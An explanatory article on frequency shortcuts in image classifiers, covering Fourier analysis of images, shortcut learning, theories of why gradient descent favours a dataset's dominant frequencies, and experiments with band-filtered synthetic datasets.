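# Frequency shortcuts in image classifiers

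## Images as sums of frequencies, and what a shortcut is

A frequency shortcut is a small set of spatial frequencies that an image classifier relies on to assign a class, in place of the object's other features. Spatial frequency is how fast brightness oscillates across an image in a given direction. It is high across a distant picket fence and low across a sky that pales towards the horizon. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) removed 95% of the frequencies from every test image for a network trained on ten classes of photographs. The network still recognised just over half of the container ships. They judged that no person would classify a picture from what remained.

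Wang, Veldhuis, Brune and Strisciuglio (2022) proposed the term "frequency shortcut" in a machine-learning workshop paper, *Frequency Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*. The term combines Fourier analysis, which describes any image as a sum of waves, with shortcut learning, the tendency of trained classifiers to succeed in ways their designers did not intend.

### The Fourier transform of an image

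Take a greyscale image with M rows and N columns, and write f(m, n) for the brightness of the pixel in row m and column n. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform turns these M × N brightness values into M × N new numbers:

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m,\,n} f(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i\,(um/M\,+\,vn/N)}$$

The sum runs over every pixel, with rows and columns numbered from 0. Each pair (u, v) stands for a wave with u full cycles from the top of the image to the bottom and v from left to right. The exponential combines a cosine and a sine: $e^{-i\theta}=\cos\theta-i\sin\theta$. So the formula multiplies the image by a striped pattern, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. The total is large when the image contains stripes of that spacing and direction, and close to zero when it does not.

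F(u, v) is a complex number, and it has a size and an angle. The size, |F(u, v)|, is the amplitude: how strong the wave is in this image. The angle is the phase, which fixes where the crests of the wave lie. The inverse transform adds all the waves up again and returns the original image exactly:

$$f(m,n)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{u,\,v} F(u,v)\,e^{2\pi i\,(um/M\,+\,vn/N)}$$

At u = v = 0 the exponential equals 1 everywhere, so the coefficient at this "zero frequency" is the sum of all the pixel values, or the average brightness multiplied by the number of pixels. Low frequencies, those near zero, carry gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies carry fine detail. The image-processing tutorial *Fourier transform* gives the example of a squirrel photograph in which the smooth grey background needs mainly low frequencies, while the hairs of the tail need high ones. Pictures of a spectrum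 usually place the zero frequency in the centre and the highest frequencies at the borders.

Such pictures always look the same when turned upside down, because the frequencies of a real image come in mirrored pairs. The waves (u, v) and (−u, −v) have the same stripes, and their exponentials differ only in the sign of the imaginary part. Brightness values are ordinary real numbers, so F(−u, −v) must have the same amplitude as F(u, v) and the opposite phase. Either wave alone has imaginary values and is no picture at all. Together their imaginary parts cancel and leave one ordinary cosine wave. (A few frequencies, the zero frequency among them, are their own mirror image.)

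To filter an image, researchers multiply its transform by a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that keeps some frequencies and deletes the rest, and then apply the inverse transform. For colour images, they use the same mask on all three channels.

### A worked example with eight pixels

A single row of pixels is enough to go through the whole procedure by hand. Let the brightness values be 8, 4, 4, 4, 8, 4, 4, 4: a thin bright stripe at every fourth pixel. With one dimension the transform shrinks to

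$$A_k=\sum_{m=0}^{7}a_m\,e^{-2\pi i km/8}$$

which is the convention of NumPy, a widely used numerical library for the Python programming language. For k = 0 the sum is 40. For k = 2 the exponential runs through 1, −i, −1, i and then repeats, so each group of four pixels contributes 8 − 4i − 4 + 4i = 4, and the two groups make 8. For k = 4 it alternates between 1 and −1. Each group then gives 8 − 4 + 4 − 4 = 4, and the total is again 8. Frequency 6 is the mirror image of frequency 2 (counting is circular, so 6 and −2 are the same frequency in a row of eight) and also comes to 8. For odd k the second group of four cancels the first. The transform is therefore 40, 0, 8, 0, 8, 0, 8, 0.

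The inverse transform divides the coefficients by eight, so the row is the sum of an average brightness of 5, a wave of height 2 that repeats every four pixels (from frequencies 2 and 6), and a wave of height 1 that changes sign at every pixel (from frequency 4). Masking removes some of these components.

| Frequencies kept | Row after the inverse transform |
|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | 8, 4, 4, 4, 8, 4, 4, 4 |
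| 0, 2, 6 | 7, 5, 3, 5, 7, 5, 3, 5 |
| 0, 4 | 6, 4, 6, 4, 6, 4, 6, 4 |
| 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |

Removing frequency 4 leaves the stripes in place but blurs them. Every pixel changes because each wave spans the whole row. A mask that kept frequency 2 but dropped its partner, frequency 6, would give 6, 5+i, 4, 5−i and so on, and a screen cannot display complex numbers. A program has to mask both frequencies together or discard the imaginary part afterwards.

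The row also shows how phase differs from amplitude. Shifting it one pixel to the right gives 4, 8, 4, 4, 4, 8, 4, 4, which changes $A_2$ to −8i and $A_4$ to −8. This moves the stripes and changes their phases, but every amplitude stays the same.

In photographs, phase usually matters more to the eye than amplitude. In *Phase in Speech and Pictures*, Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) set every amplitude of an image to one, left the phases alone, and found that many recognisable features survived. When they kept only the amplitudes, they got a small bright region on a dark ground, unlike the original. Wichmann (2003) noted that people will usually still see a tank when a picture of one is given the amplitudes of a flower. Amplitude can matter more in textures if nearly all of it sits at a few frequencies, according to the documentation page *Amplitude swapping*. This exception bears on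 frequency shortcuts, which Wang and colleagues found, in their 2022 workshop paper, often correspond to textures made of specific frequencies. Masking does not act on amplitude alone, because the frequencies that survive it keep both their amplitude and their phase.

### What 5% of the frequencies amounts to

Image classifiers commonly take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels. The transform of such an image has 224 × 224 = 50,176 frequencies, and 5% of them is about 2,500. Because the frequencies come in mirrored pairs, 2,500 of them make only about 1,250 separate waves.

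How much of the image these frequencies preserve depends on which ones they are. The 2,500 lowest would fill a 50 by 50 square in the centre of the spectrum and hold as much detail as a thumbnail of 50 by 50 pixels, in which a person could often make out a ship. They would also carry far more than 5% of the image's contrast, since amplitudes in photographs tend to fall as frequency rises. But the sets that Wang and colleagues found usually mix low and high frequencies, and many are scattered over the spectrum. It is therefore imprecise to call them a "narrow band", because a band is a continuous range, such as every frequency between 10 and 15 cycles per image. The claim about shortcuts is only that the set is small.

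Wang and colleagues call this kind of mask a dominant frequency map (DFM). It marks the frequencies that matter most for one class and one trained model. They identified these frequencies by removing frequencies and recording how the model's errors changed. An image rebuilt from only the marked frequencies is a DFM-filtered image.

### Classifiers and their training

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes in pixel values and produces a score for each class. A final step converts the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which for classification is normally the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For a picture of a container ship, the loss is about 0.1 if the classifier gives "container ship" a probability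 of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives a probability of 0.01. The training program computes the loss on a small batch of labelled images, works out which direction to move each weight to lower it, takes a small step that way, and repeats this with the next batch. Wang and colleagues went through their training images 200 times in batches of 16. The loss depends only on the classifier's answer, so a correct answer based on the ship's hull and an equally confident one based on something else in the picture have the same loss.

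Most experiments on frequency shortcuts use photographs from ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, or ImageNet-10, a subset with ten classes that include zebra, Siamese cat and container ship. Three network designs recur in these experiments. VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image and respond to local patterns wherever they occur. ResNet is also convolutional, but it has extra connections that skip layers, which makes deep stacks easier to train. The number in a name like ResNet18 or VGG16 is the number of layers. The vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches and combines information from all of them at every stage. Sliding a grid of weights across an image multiplies each of the image's frequencies by a fixed factor, apart from effects at the borders, so even a single convolutional filter can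 strengthen some frequencies and suppress others.

### Shortcut learning

The best-known shortcut involves horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images. About one fifth of its horse pictures carry a small source tag in a corner. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined a classifier with excellent accuracy on this benchmark, using a method that traces a decision back to the pixels responsible for it. For some horse pictures, the tag was mostly responsible for the decision. Cutting the tag out markedly weakened the classifier's evidence for "horse", and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the competition's organisers and entrants had overlooked the tags for years.

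The classifier that used the tags was an older type built on Fisher vectors, a statistical summary of small image patches. The story is often told as one about neural networks, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) presents it that way. When Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a neural network on the same pictures, removing the tag left its decision virtually unchanged. But the network identified aeroplanes partly by the padding that the researchers had added to make the images square, because the padding around aeroplanes was usually a uniform blue.

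Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. Most later work cites this definition, which relies on a distinction between two kinds of test. In-distribution test images come from the same source as the training images, typically because someone shuffled one collection and split it in two. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images differ systematically from the training images. A tag-reading rule passes the in-distribution test, where the tags are as common as in training, but fails on images of horses from other sources.

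In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The classes could be separated by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers varied the arrangement. People would have used shape, but nothing in the training images favours shape over position. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the "intended" rule depends on the observer, so calling a rule a "shortcut" is partly a statement about what people wanted. They also mention that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut because of its design, so the outcome depends on the architecture as well as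 the data.

Source tags and positions are visible, so someone who suspects them can crop the tag or move the star. Wang and colleagues' workshop paper contrasts these explicit shortcuts with implicit ones, which lie in the statistics of the images. For example, photographs of one class may have, on average, slightly more amplitude at certain frequencies than photographs of the other classes. That difference can be enough to separate the classes, even though no single photograph contains an object one could identify as the shortcut. A map of the pixels that influenced the classification does not help much either, because each wave covers the entire image. Geirhos and colleagues had already included high-frequency patterns, almost invisible to humans, among the subtler shortcuts that researchers had discovered.

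The eight-pixel row can illustrate a shortcut on a small scale. A rule that labels a row "striped" whenever the amplitude at frequency 2 exceeds 4 accepts both the original row and the softened one, 7, 5, 3, 5, 7, 5, 3, 5, which lacks the fine detail. It would also accept any other object with stripes at the same spacing. Researchers look for both properties when they search for frequency shortcuts in real networks. The few frequencies should be enough for the network to recognize images of the class, and they should also lead it to assign images of other things to that class.

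### Counting correct and false recognitions

Two rates measure these properties. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of a class's images that the network assigns to that class. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other images that the network wrongly assigns to that class. Neither is informative alone, since a network that labeled every image "container ship" would have both a TPR and an FPR of 1 for that class.

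The ImageNet-10 test set has 50 images in each of its ten classes, so 50 images show container ships and 450 show other things. Wang and colleagues filtered all 500 with the container-ship mask and obtained a TPR of 0.54 and an FPR of 0.189 from a ResNet18. The network correctly classified 27 of the 50 container ships and misclassified 85 of the 450 other images as container ships. On the unfiltered images, it had correctly classified 47 container ships and misclassified 6 other images as container ships.

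The network thus answered "container ship" 112 times on the filtered images and was right 27 times, or about a quarter of the time. Random guessing with the same number of "container ship" answers would have been right about 11 times. The surviving frequencies therefore carry information about ships, but they also push the network towards that answer when there is no ship in the picture. Wang and colleagues take a high TPR together with a high FPR as the sign of a frequency shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut differently, requiring a failure on OOD images, and how much accuracy on filtered images can prove is disputed.

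## Why gradient descent favours a dataset's dominant frequencies

The frequencies a network uses depend on the path of training as well as the loss. Gradient descent, which trains a network in small steps that lower the loss, starts from random weights and strengthens some parts of the network long before others. In *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023) worked out that, in one simplified kind of convolutional network, gradient descent strengthens the strongest frequencies in the patterns that make up the classes' average images, whether low or high.

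### Function frequency and spatial frequency

This result is easy to confuse with a better-known one. Several groups reported in 2018 and 2019 that neural networks fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts, a tendency they named "spectral bias" or the "frequency principle". Here "frequency" means function frequency, which is how fast the network's output changes as its input changes. He, Hu and colleagues (2024) complain in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* that researchers often mistake function frequency for spatial frequency.

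For the eight-pixel rows, a score that rises steadily with the amplitude at frequency 4 depends on the highest spatial frequency a row can hold, but its function frequency is low because it varies slowly with its input. A score that goes up and down with every unit of average brightness has a high function frequency, although it depends only on spatial frequency zero. Under spectral bias, a network should fit the first score sooner, even though that score depends on a higher spatial frequency. Spectral bias therefore does not imply that networks learn an image's low spatial frequencies first.

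The two kinds of frequency do coincide for a network that takes in a pixel's coordinates and outputs its brightness. The function it learns is the image itself, and the network produces a blurred version before the details. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) also describes a proof that a simple network with one convolutional layer learns low spatial frequencies first when trained to generate an image.

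Classification is a different task and does not inherently favour low spatial frequencies. Networks often learn them first in practice, but He and colleagues attribute this to the datasets, since in photographs low frequencies usually contribute most to the patterns a network learns from.

### The patterns behind the class averages

Pinson and colleagues consider images of n by n pixels, each flattened into a column x of n² brightness values. The label y is a column of p numbers, one for each class, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The network convolves the image with a single kernel, then applies a layer of weights to the result to compute p scores. It has no non-linear step, so every score is a weighted sum of pixel values.

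Everything this network learns about the labels comes from the input-output correlation matrix

$$\Sigma^{yx}=\langle y\,x^{T}\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the training images. Each row of the matrix is the average image of one class, multiplied by that class's share of the dataset. A singular value decomposition, $\Sigma^{yx}=USV^{T}$, breaks these averages down into p patterns that do not overlap. The patterns are the singular vectors $\phi^{\alpha}$, numbered from α = 0 in order of decreasing strength, and each is itself an image. The singular value $s_\alpha$ is the strength of pattern α, and the matrix U records how much of it goes into each class average, and with which sign.

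Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes of eight-pixel rows, whose average pixel values are 7, 5, 3, 5, 7, 5, 3, 5 and 3, 5, 7, 5, 3, 5, 7, 5. The strongest pattern is a uniform grey that both classes share, with a singular value of 10. The second is a wave at frequency 2, with a singular value of about 2.8. Adding the wave to the grey gives the first class's average, and subtracting it gives the second's.

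With more classes, the singular vectors run from broad distinctions to fine ones. Pinson and colleagues also computed them for the first four classes of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, after subtracting the overall average. The strongest remaining pattern showed a central object on a blue background and mainly identified aeroplanes. The next identified cars by a reddish colour and a vague frontal view, and the last identified birds by a central object on a largely green background. A linear network therefore learns the colour of the surroundings among the first things it learns about these classes.

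### How each kernel frequency grows

The effect of a convolution on an image's frequencies has a compact form. If k is the flattened kernel and Q is the matrix that performs the two-dimensional Fourier transform (scaled by 1/n), the whole convolution equals the matrix

$$n\,Q^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(Qk)\,Q$$

Read from right to left, this expression transforms the image, multiplies frequency j by $n(Qk)_j$, and transforms the result back. Training can change only the multipliers, so a convolution cannot take on the shape of a singular vector directly, unlike a fully connected layer, in which every output has its own weight for every pixel.

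For small random starting weights, Pinson and colleagues derived an approximate growth equation for each multiplier:

$$\frac{d\,|(Qk)_j|^2}{dt}=2n\lambda\;|(Qk)_j|^2\;|(Q\phi^{\alpha})_j|\;(s_\alpha-a_\alpha)$$

Here t is training time, counted in images, and λ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. $|(Qk)_j|$ is the kernel's amplitude at frequency j. It appears squared because the weights of the second layer grow in step with the kernel, so the square measures how strongly the frequency passes through the whole network. $|(Q\phi^{\alpha})_j|$ is the amplitude of the same frequency in singular vector α, which the dataset fixes. The last factor is the distance still to go: $s_\alpha$ is the true strength of the pattern, and $a_\alpha$ is its strength in the network's current predictions. All the frequencies in the pattern contribute to $a_\alpha$:

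$$a_\alpha=n\,c_\alpha\sum_j |(Qk)_j|^2\,|(Q\phi^{\alpha})_j|$$

The constant $c_\alpha$ depends on how strongly the pattern varies in the training images.

Each frequency's gain grows in proportion to its current size, as with compound interest, and the frequency's amplitude in the singular vector sets the rate. Suppose one frequency has twice the amplitude of another in the same singular vector, and their gains start equal and small. The factor $2n\lambda(s_\alpha-a_\alpha)$ is always the same for both, so the logarithm of the first gain grows exactly twice as fast as that of the second. When the second gain has grown 10-fold, the first has grown 100-fold, and by the time the second has grown 1,000-fold, the first has grown a million-fold. Although the dataset contains only twice as much of the first frequency, at the 10-fold point it already contributes 20 times as much to $a_\alpha$ as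 the second, because it has 10 times the gain and twice the amplitude.

When $a_\alpha$ reaches $s_\alpha$, growth stops for every frequency in the pattern at once. The weaker frequency never catches up, because the stronger one has already removed the error that would have driven its growth. Pinson and colleagues call this a "soft winner-takes-all" process, since several strong frequencies can survive together. Smaller starting weights make the selection sharper because they leave more room for growth before the error is gone. A frequency that happens to start high can also beat a slightly stronger one.

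The network learns patterns with large singular values first, each in a fairly sudden step. If a later pattern contains a frequency that an earlier one has already strengthened, that frequency has a head start. The strongest frequencies of the broadest distinctions therefore tend to dominate the final kernel, even for finer distinctions where they are less prominent.

### Assumptions and experiments

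The derivation depends on strong assumptions. The network is linear, with a single kernel that is as large as the image and wraps around at the edges. The loss is the squared difference between scores and labels, whereas most classifiers use the logarithmic loss. The learning rate and the starting weights are small. The images in each class are nearly identical, so their average describes each of them well. The growth equation also requires that no frequency appear in more than one singular vector.

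Photographs violate the last two assumptions, and ordinary networks violate most of the others. Most kernels in a ResNet are 3 by 3 pixels, which is too small to pass one frequency while blocking those close to it. Any sharp frequency selection must therefore come from many kernels and layers acting together, which the theory does not describe.

Pinson and colleagues relaxed the assumptions about the data by training their linear convolutional network on 20,000 images from the four CIFAR-10 classes. Its kernel still became a sparse mixture of the dominant frequencies. A fully connected linear network had learned all the patterns after about 18,000 training samples, with a loss of around 0.21 on both training and test images, and then began to overfit. The convolutional network needed far more samples but did not overfit, perhaps because it used so few frequencies.

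They then trained deeper networks on all ten classes. These had four convolutional layers, each with 16 channels and 8 by 8 pixel kernels, followed by two fully connected layers. One version was linear, while the other had non-linear activations and pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Training made 25 passes through 50,000 images in batches of eight, started from weights at a tenth of their usual scale, and was repeated five times. In both versions the patterns emerged in order and in steps, though later in the non-linear one. Both ended with the same pattern strengths, but the non-linear network reached a lower loss, so it must have learned something that class averages do not contain.

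This test supports the theory's claim about the order in which deep networks learn class distinctions. It does not test the claim that they learn them with only a few frequencies, because it tracked the strengths $a_\alpha$ and not the frequencies inside the networks.

Other results suggest that the linear theory describes the early training of non-linear networks. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Kalimeris and colleagues found that a linear classifier accounts for most of a network's early improvement. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) derives a similar result for a two-layer non-linear network. To a first approximation, the network's early updates repeatedly multiply its weights by a matrix of correlations between labels and inputs, which amplifies the singular vectors with the largest singular values.

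### Strong frequencies and informative ones

A frequency can be strong in a dataset without helping to tell the classes apart. In *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) separated the effect of a frequency's strength from that of the class information it carries. They measured strength as spectral density, the squared amplitude summed around a ring of equal spatial frequency. To track what a ResNet50 was learning from CIFAR-10, they computed how sensitive its loss was to each input frequency after every pass through the data. The peak in sensitivity moved from low to high frequencies within about 20 passes and stayed there for the remaining 180 or so. Test accuracy rose fastest during the first 15 passes.

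One experiment used filters to add high-frequency content to every image in a dataset. One version of the dataset used the same filters for all classes, and the other used different filters for each class, with the same target spectrum for both. Early in training, the network's sensitivity followed the spectrum of the images in both versions. But when only frequencies above 10 cycles per image were available, the network trained with class-specific filters classified 79.0% of images correctly, compared with 43.2% for an ordinary network and 20.4% for the one trained with common filters. Each network's test images had received the same treatment as its training images.

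In another experiment, Lin and colleagues combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of an image from a different class, and labelled the result with the class of the second image. To a person, each picture looked mislabelled. A network trained on these pictures scored 64.2% on normal test images stripped of frequencies up to 12 cycles, compared with 15.9% for an ordinary network. On images with only those frequencies, it scored 9.5%, about the level of chance, compared with 81.5% for the ordinary network. Even so, early in training it was most sensitive to low frequencies, which were strong but useless for predicting the label. Its peak sensitivity then moved to high frequencies much sooner than usual.

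Lin and colleagues conclude that spectral density mainly affects what a network learns first, while class consistency, or how closely a frequency's content goes with the label, mainly affects what it can discriminate. This fits the growth equation only loosely, because spectral density averages the strength of waves in individual images, wherever their crests lie. Pinson and colleagues average the images first, so waves with crests in different places cancel.

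Averaging can cancel out a texture's frequency when the texture's position varies. Suppose a class consists of the row 7, 5, 3, 5, 7, 5, 3, 5 shifted by zero, one, two or three pixels equally often. Every row has the same amplitude at frequency 2, but the class average is a uniform 5. The correlation matrix therefore does not contain that frequency, and no linear network can separate the class from plain grey rows of brightness 5. Pinson and colleagues suggest that their theory could help explain why convolutional networks rely on textures, but for textures whose position varies freely, that explanation requires a non-linear network.

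Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, give part of the explanation. They trained a small non-linear network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on normal patches and on patches whose phases had been swapped with those of the other class. Early in training the network did equally well on both, so it was using amplitudes alone. Later, it did worse on the swapped patches. They also proved that phase information is very slow to learn when all frequencies are equally strong, with the number of samples needed in their model growing roughly as the cube of the number of pixels. Experiments and a partly conjectural analysis indicate that the uneven spectra of real images greatly speed up learning from phase, even when both classes have the same spectrum. The work compares amplitude with phase at any frequency,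 so it does not predict which frequencies a network will select. However, it does make it likely that networks learn amplitude differences between classes, which implicit shortcuts rely on, early in training.

### Simplicity bias

Frequency selection resembles a more general tendency called simplicity bias, in which trained networks use the easiest feature that separates the classes and may neglect others that would work as well or better. Shah and colleagues (2020) studied this bias with artificial data in which several coordinates each predicted the label. One coordinate separated the classes with a single threshold, while another needed two because one class lay between two groups of the other. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* recounts that the networks relied on the single-threshold coordinate even when it left a smaller margin between the classes, and that this could harm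 their performance on noisier or more difficult tasks.

Researchers use the word "simple" in several ways that are not equivalent, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out. It can refer to low function frequency, for example, or to the number of flat pieces in the network's function. In the theory of Pinson and colleagues, the easy feature is the one with the largest amplitude and singular value. A scattered set of high frequencies can be easy in this sense, even if it looks complicated to a person.

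More data may weaken the preference. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels as briefly as possible, counting both the length of the rule and the length of its list of errors. A simple shortcut is short to describe but leaves errors to list. As the dataset grows, so does the list, until a more complex and accurate rule gives a shorter total description. Networks followed this sequence on a partly synthetic benchmark. By this account, extra data helps only if the shortcut makes mistakes on it, and the shortcut may make few mistakes on more photographs from the same source.

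### Why shortcuts persist after training

A feature that a network learns early need not dominate in the end, because in the growth equation every pattern eventually reaches its full strength. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) explain in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* why an imbalance can remain. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs that measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output for the other. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output that training fits independently, and the error in each eigenfunction shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. Lim and colleagues also use the term "spectral bias" for this, although it involves neither spatial frequency nor, directly, function frequency.

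They analysed a linear network on data that form clusters, with the shortcut feature present in the large clusters and absent from the small ones. The directions of large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. They also keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight of cluster k has the size

$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k m_k}{\sigma^2+\pi_k m_k^2}$$

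where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m_k$ is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and σ² = 1, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 10% gets 0.09. Without any variance, both would get a weight of 1. Pinson and colleagues assumed this variance away when they treated the images of a class as nearly identical.

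Lim and colleagues extended the analysis to a ResNet18 pretrained on other images. On photographs of birds and faces, the labels that the network actually followed aligned better with the top eigenfunctions than the correct labels did. The researchers had chosen these labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which guaranteed that the labels would match the predictions but not that they would align with the eigenfunctions. They tested corner patches, colours, backgrounds and facial attributes. The same mathematics would apply to a wave shared by many images of a class, but they did not test any set of Fourier frequencies.

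*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) derives exact equations for a more realistic case, the training of non-linear convolutional networks with small kernels, and includes the effect of correlations between positions in the image. The equations describe how closely a network's kernel matches the one that generated the labels, but they do not break the kernel down into image frequencies. The growth equation of 2023 therefore has no counterpart yet for the networks in which researchers look for shortcuts.

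### Why a set of frequencies should belong to one class

The theory explains why a network might rely on few frequencies, but not why those frequencies would differ between classes. All the classes share one kernel, and its frequencies come from singular vectors, which usually mix several classes. In the experiments with pure waves, each class had its own frequencies only because Pinson and colleagues built the images that way.

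The theory allows class-specific sets of frequencies. If a singular vector mainly distinguishes one class, as the reddish pattern did for cars, its dominant frequencies will matter mostly for that class, and the second layer can connect them to that class's score. Deep networks have many kernels and could keep these sets further apart. But the growth equation doesn't require each class to have its own singular vector, and with 1,000 classes, most singular vectors are likely to separate groups of classes.

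He and colleagues nevertheless treat the equation as evidence for frequency shortcuts, and base a method of altering training images on it. They reason that the frequencies it favours are the most discriminative. But it favours frequencies that are strong in the singular vectors, and the strongest singular vector is often the average that all classes share. The experiments of Lin and colleagues suggest that a frequency also needs content that varies with the label. They measured this for broad ranges of frequencies and for all ten classes together, so they did not establish whether a single class depends on its own small set of frequencies.

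## Experiments on which frequencies are learned first

Photographs are poorly suited to testing whether networks learn low frequencies first, because their low frequencies tend to be both strong and informative. Wang and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by building images frequency by frequency, so they could make any part of the spectrum distinctive. They then studied photographs using a measure that compares the spectra of different classes.

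### Four artificial datasets

Each dataset has four classes, C0 to C3, of 32 by 32 pixel images. Wang and colleagues divided the Fourier spectrum evenly into four frequency bands, from B1 (the lowest) to B4 (the highest). Images in C3 contain frequencies from only one band, those in C0 and C1 from the other three, and those in C2 from all four. The datasets differ in which band is used for C3.

| Dataset | C0 and C1 | C2 | C3 |
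|---|---|---|---|
| First | B2, B3, B4 | B1, B2, B3, B4 | B1 |
| Second | B1, B3, B4 | B1, B2, B3, B4 | B2 |
| Third | B1, B2, B4 | B1, B2, B3, B4 | B3 |
| Fourth | B1, B2, B3 | B1, B2, B3, B4 | B4 |

To make an image, a program draws at least eight frequencies from the bands of its class and applies the inverse transform. The chance of a draw depends on the distance from the centre of the spectrum, $r=\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$:

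$$\Pr(r)=\frac{S}{r+1}$$

The constant S makes the probabilities for all radii, from 1 to the largest, add to 1. A radius of 1 has a weight of 1/2 and a radius of 15 has a weight of 1/16, so the program draws a radius of 1 eight times as often. This imitates natural images, in which low frequencies predominate.

Because C0 and C1 share the same bands, Wang and colleagues added a feature to distinguish them. They planted a fixed pattern in every C0 image, made of the eight frequencies (1, 1), (3, 3), (5, 5) and so on up to (15, 15), and removed those frequencies from the other classes. The pattern spans the whole spectrum, and a filter that deletes two bands deletes half of the pattern. A person can immediately distinguish C3 from the other classes in all four datasets, but C1 and C2 are hard to tell apart.

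### The class confined to one band comes first

Wang and colleagues followed training with the F1-score, which combines two rates. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. Precision is the share of the images assigned to a class that really belong to it. The F1-score is their harmonic mean, which works out as

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where TP counts the correct recognitions of a class, FP the images wrongly assigned to it, and FN the images of the class that the network missed. The ResNet18 that recognised 47 of 50 container ships, with 6 false alarms, has an F1-score of 94/103, or 0.91, for that class. On the filtered images, with 27 correct recognitions and 85 false alarms, the score falls to 0.33.

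The researchers trained a ResNet18 on each artificial dataset in batches of 128 images and computed each class's score during the first 500 batches. In all four datasets, C3 generally had the highest score in the first few iterations, followed by C0. C3 also led in AlexNet (an older convolutional network), ResNet9 and VGG16. In the fourth dataset, C3 contains only the highest frequencies, so networks do not always learn low-frequency classes first. This is consistent with the theory that a dataset's dominant frequencies steer training.

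Wang and colleagues also conclude that networks can learn high frequencies first when those are the most discriminative. The experiment supports this less firmly, because C3 in the fourth dataset is also the only class without low frequencies. A network that responded only to low frequencies could identify the C3 images by their absence. The result is therefore compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that a network trained on photographs is sensitive mostly to low frequencies at first and shifts toward high frequencies later. They saw this shift both on the small CIFAR-10 images and on a reduced version of ImageNet. Deleting B4 from the C3 images early in training would help decide between the two explanations, but the filtering tests in the 2023 paper all leave C3's own band in place.

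### Removing two bands from the test images

Once training had finished, Wang and colleagues deleted two of the four bands from every test image and checked how the networks' answers changed. They reported the changes in a relative confusion matrix, which has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class:

$$\Delta^{C_i,C_j}=\frac{\mathrm{Pred}_{bs}^{C_i,C_j}-\mathrm{Pred}_{org}^{C_i,C_j}}{N_{C_i}}\times 100$$

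$\mathrm{Pred}_{org}^{C_i,C_j}$ is the number of intact images of class $C_i$ that the network assigns to $C_j$. $\mathrm{Pred}_{bs}^{C_i,C_j}$ is the same number after the band-stop filter has removed two frequency bands from the images. $N_{C_i}$ is the number of test images in class $C_i$.

For the ResNet18 trained on the fourth dataset and tested with only B1 and B4, the entry for true class C1 and predicted class C2 is +38.8. All the published entries are multiples of 0.2, as they would be with 500 test images per class. If so, the filter made the network assign 194 more C1 images to C2 than before. The other entries in the row are +8.8 for C0, −47.2 for C1 and −0.4 for C3. Each row adds up to zero because the network still assigns every image to exactly one class.

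The diagonal entries give the change in correct recognitions, in percentage points. The ranges below cover the ResNet18 in the main paper and the AlexNet, ResNet9 and VGG16 in the supplement.

| Dataset | Bands kept | C0 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | B1, B4 | −7.6 to −1.2 | −1.2 to −0.4 | −2.0 to −0.2 |
| Second | B2, B4 | −6.6 to −0.6 | −0.6 to +2.2 | −10.8 to −7.0 |
| Third | B3, B4 | −14.0 to −1.4 | −12.8 to +1.8 | −26.4 to −18.4 |
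| Fourth | B1, B4 | −5.4 to −0.2 | −47.2 to −25.2 | −3.8 to +1.0 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the entries near zero. They reason that C2 contains all four bands, so a network that still recognises it from only two of them is probably using a frequency shortcut. They also point to C0, which the networks mostly recognised from half of the planted pattern. They pay little attention to the larger losses. In the third dataset, C2 lost 18 points with the ResNet18 and 21 to 26 with the three networks in the supplement. In the fourth, C1 lost 47 points with the ResNet18 and 25 to 37 with the others. These networks evidently needed some of the missing bands.

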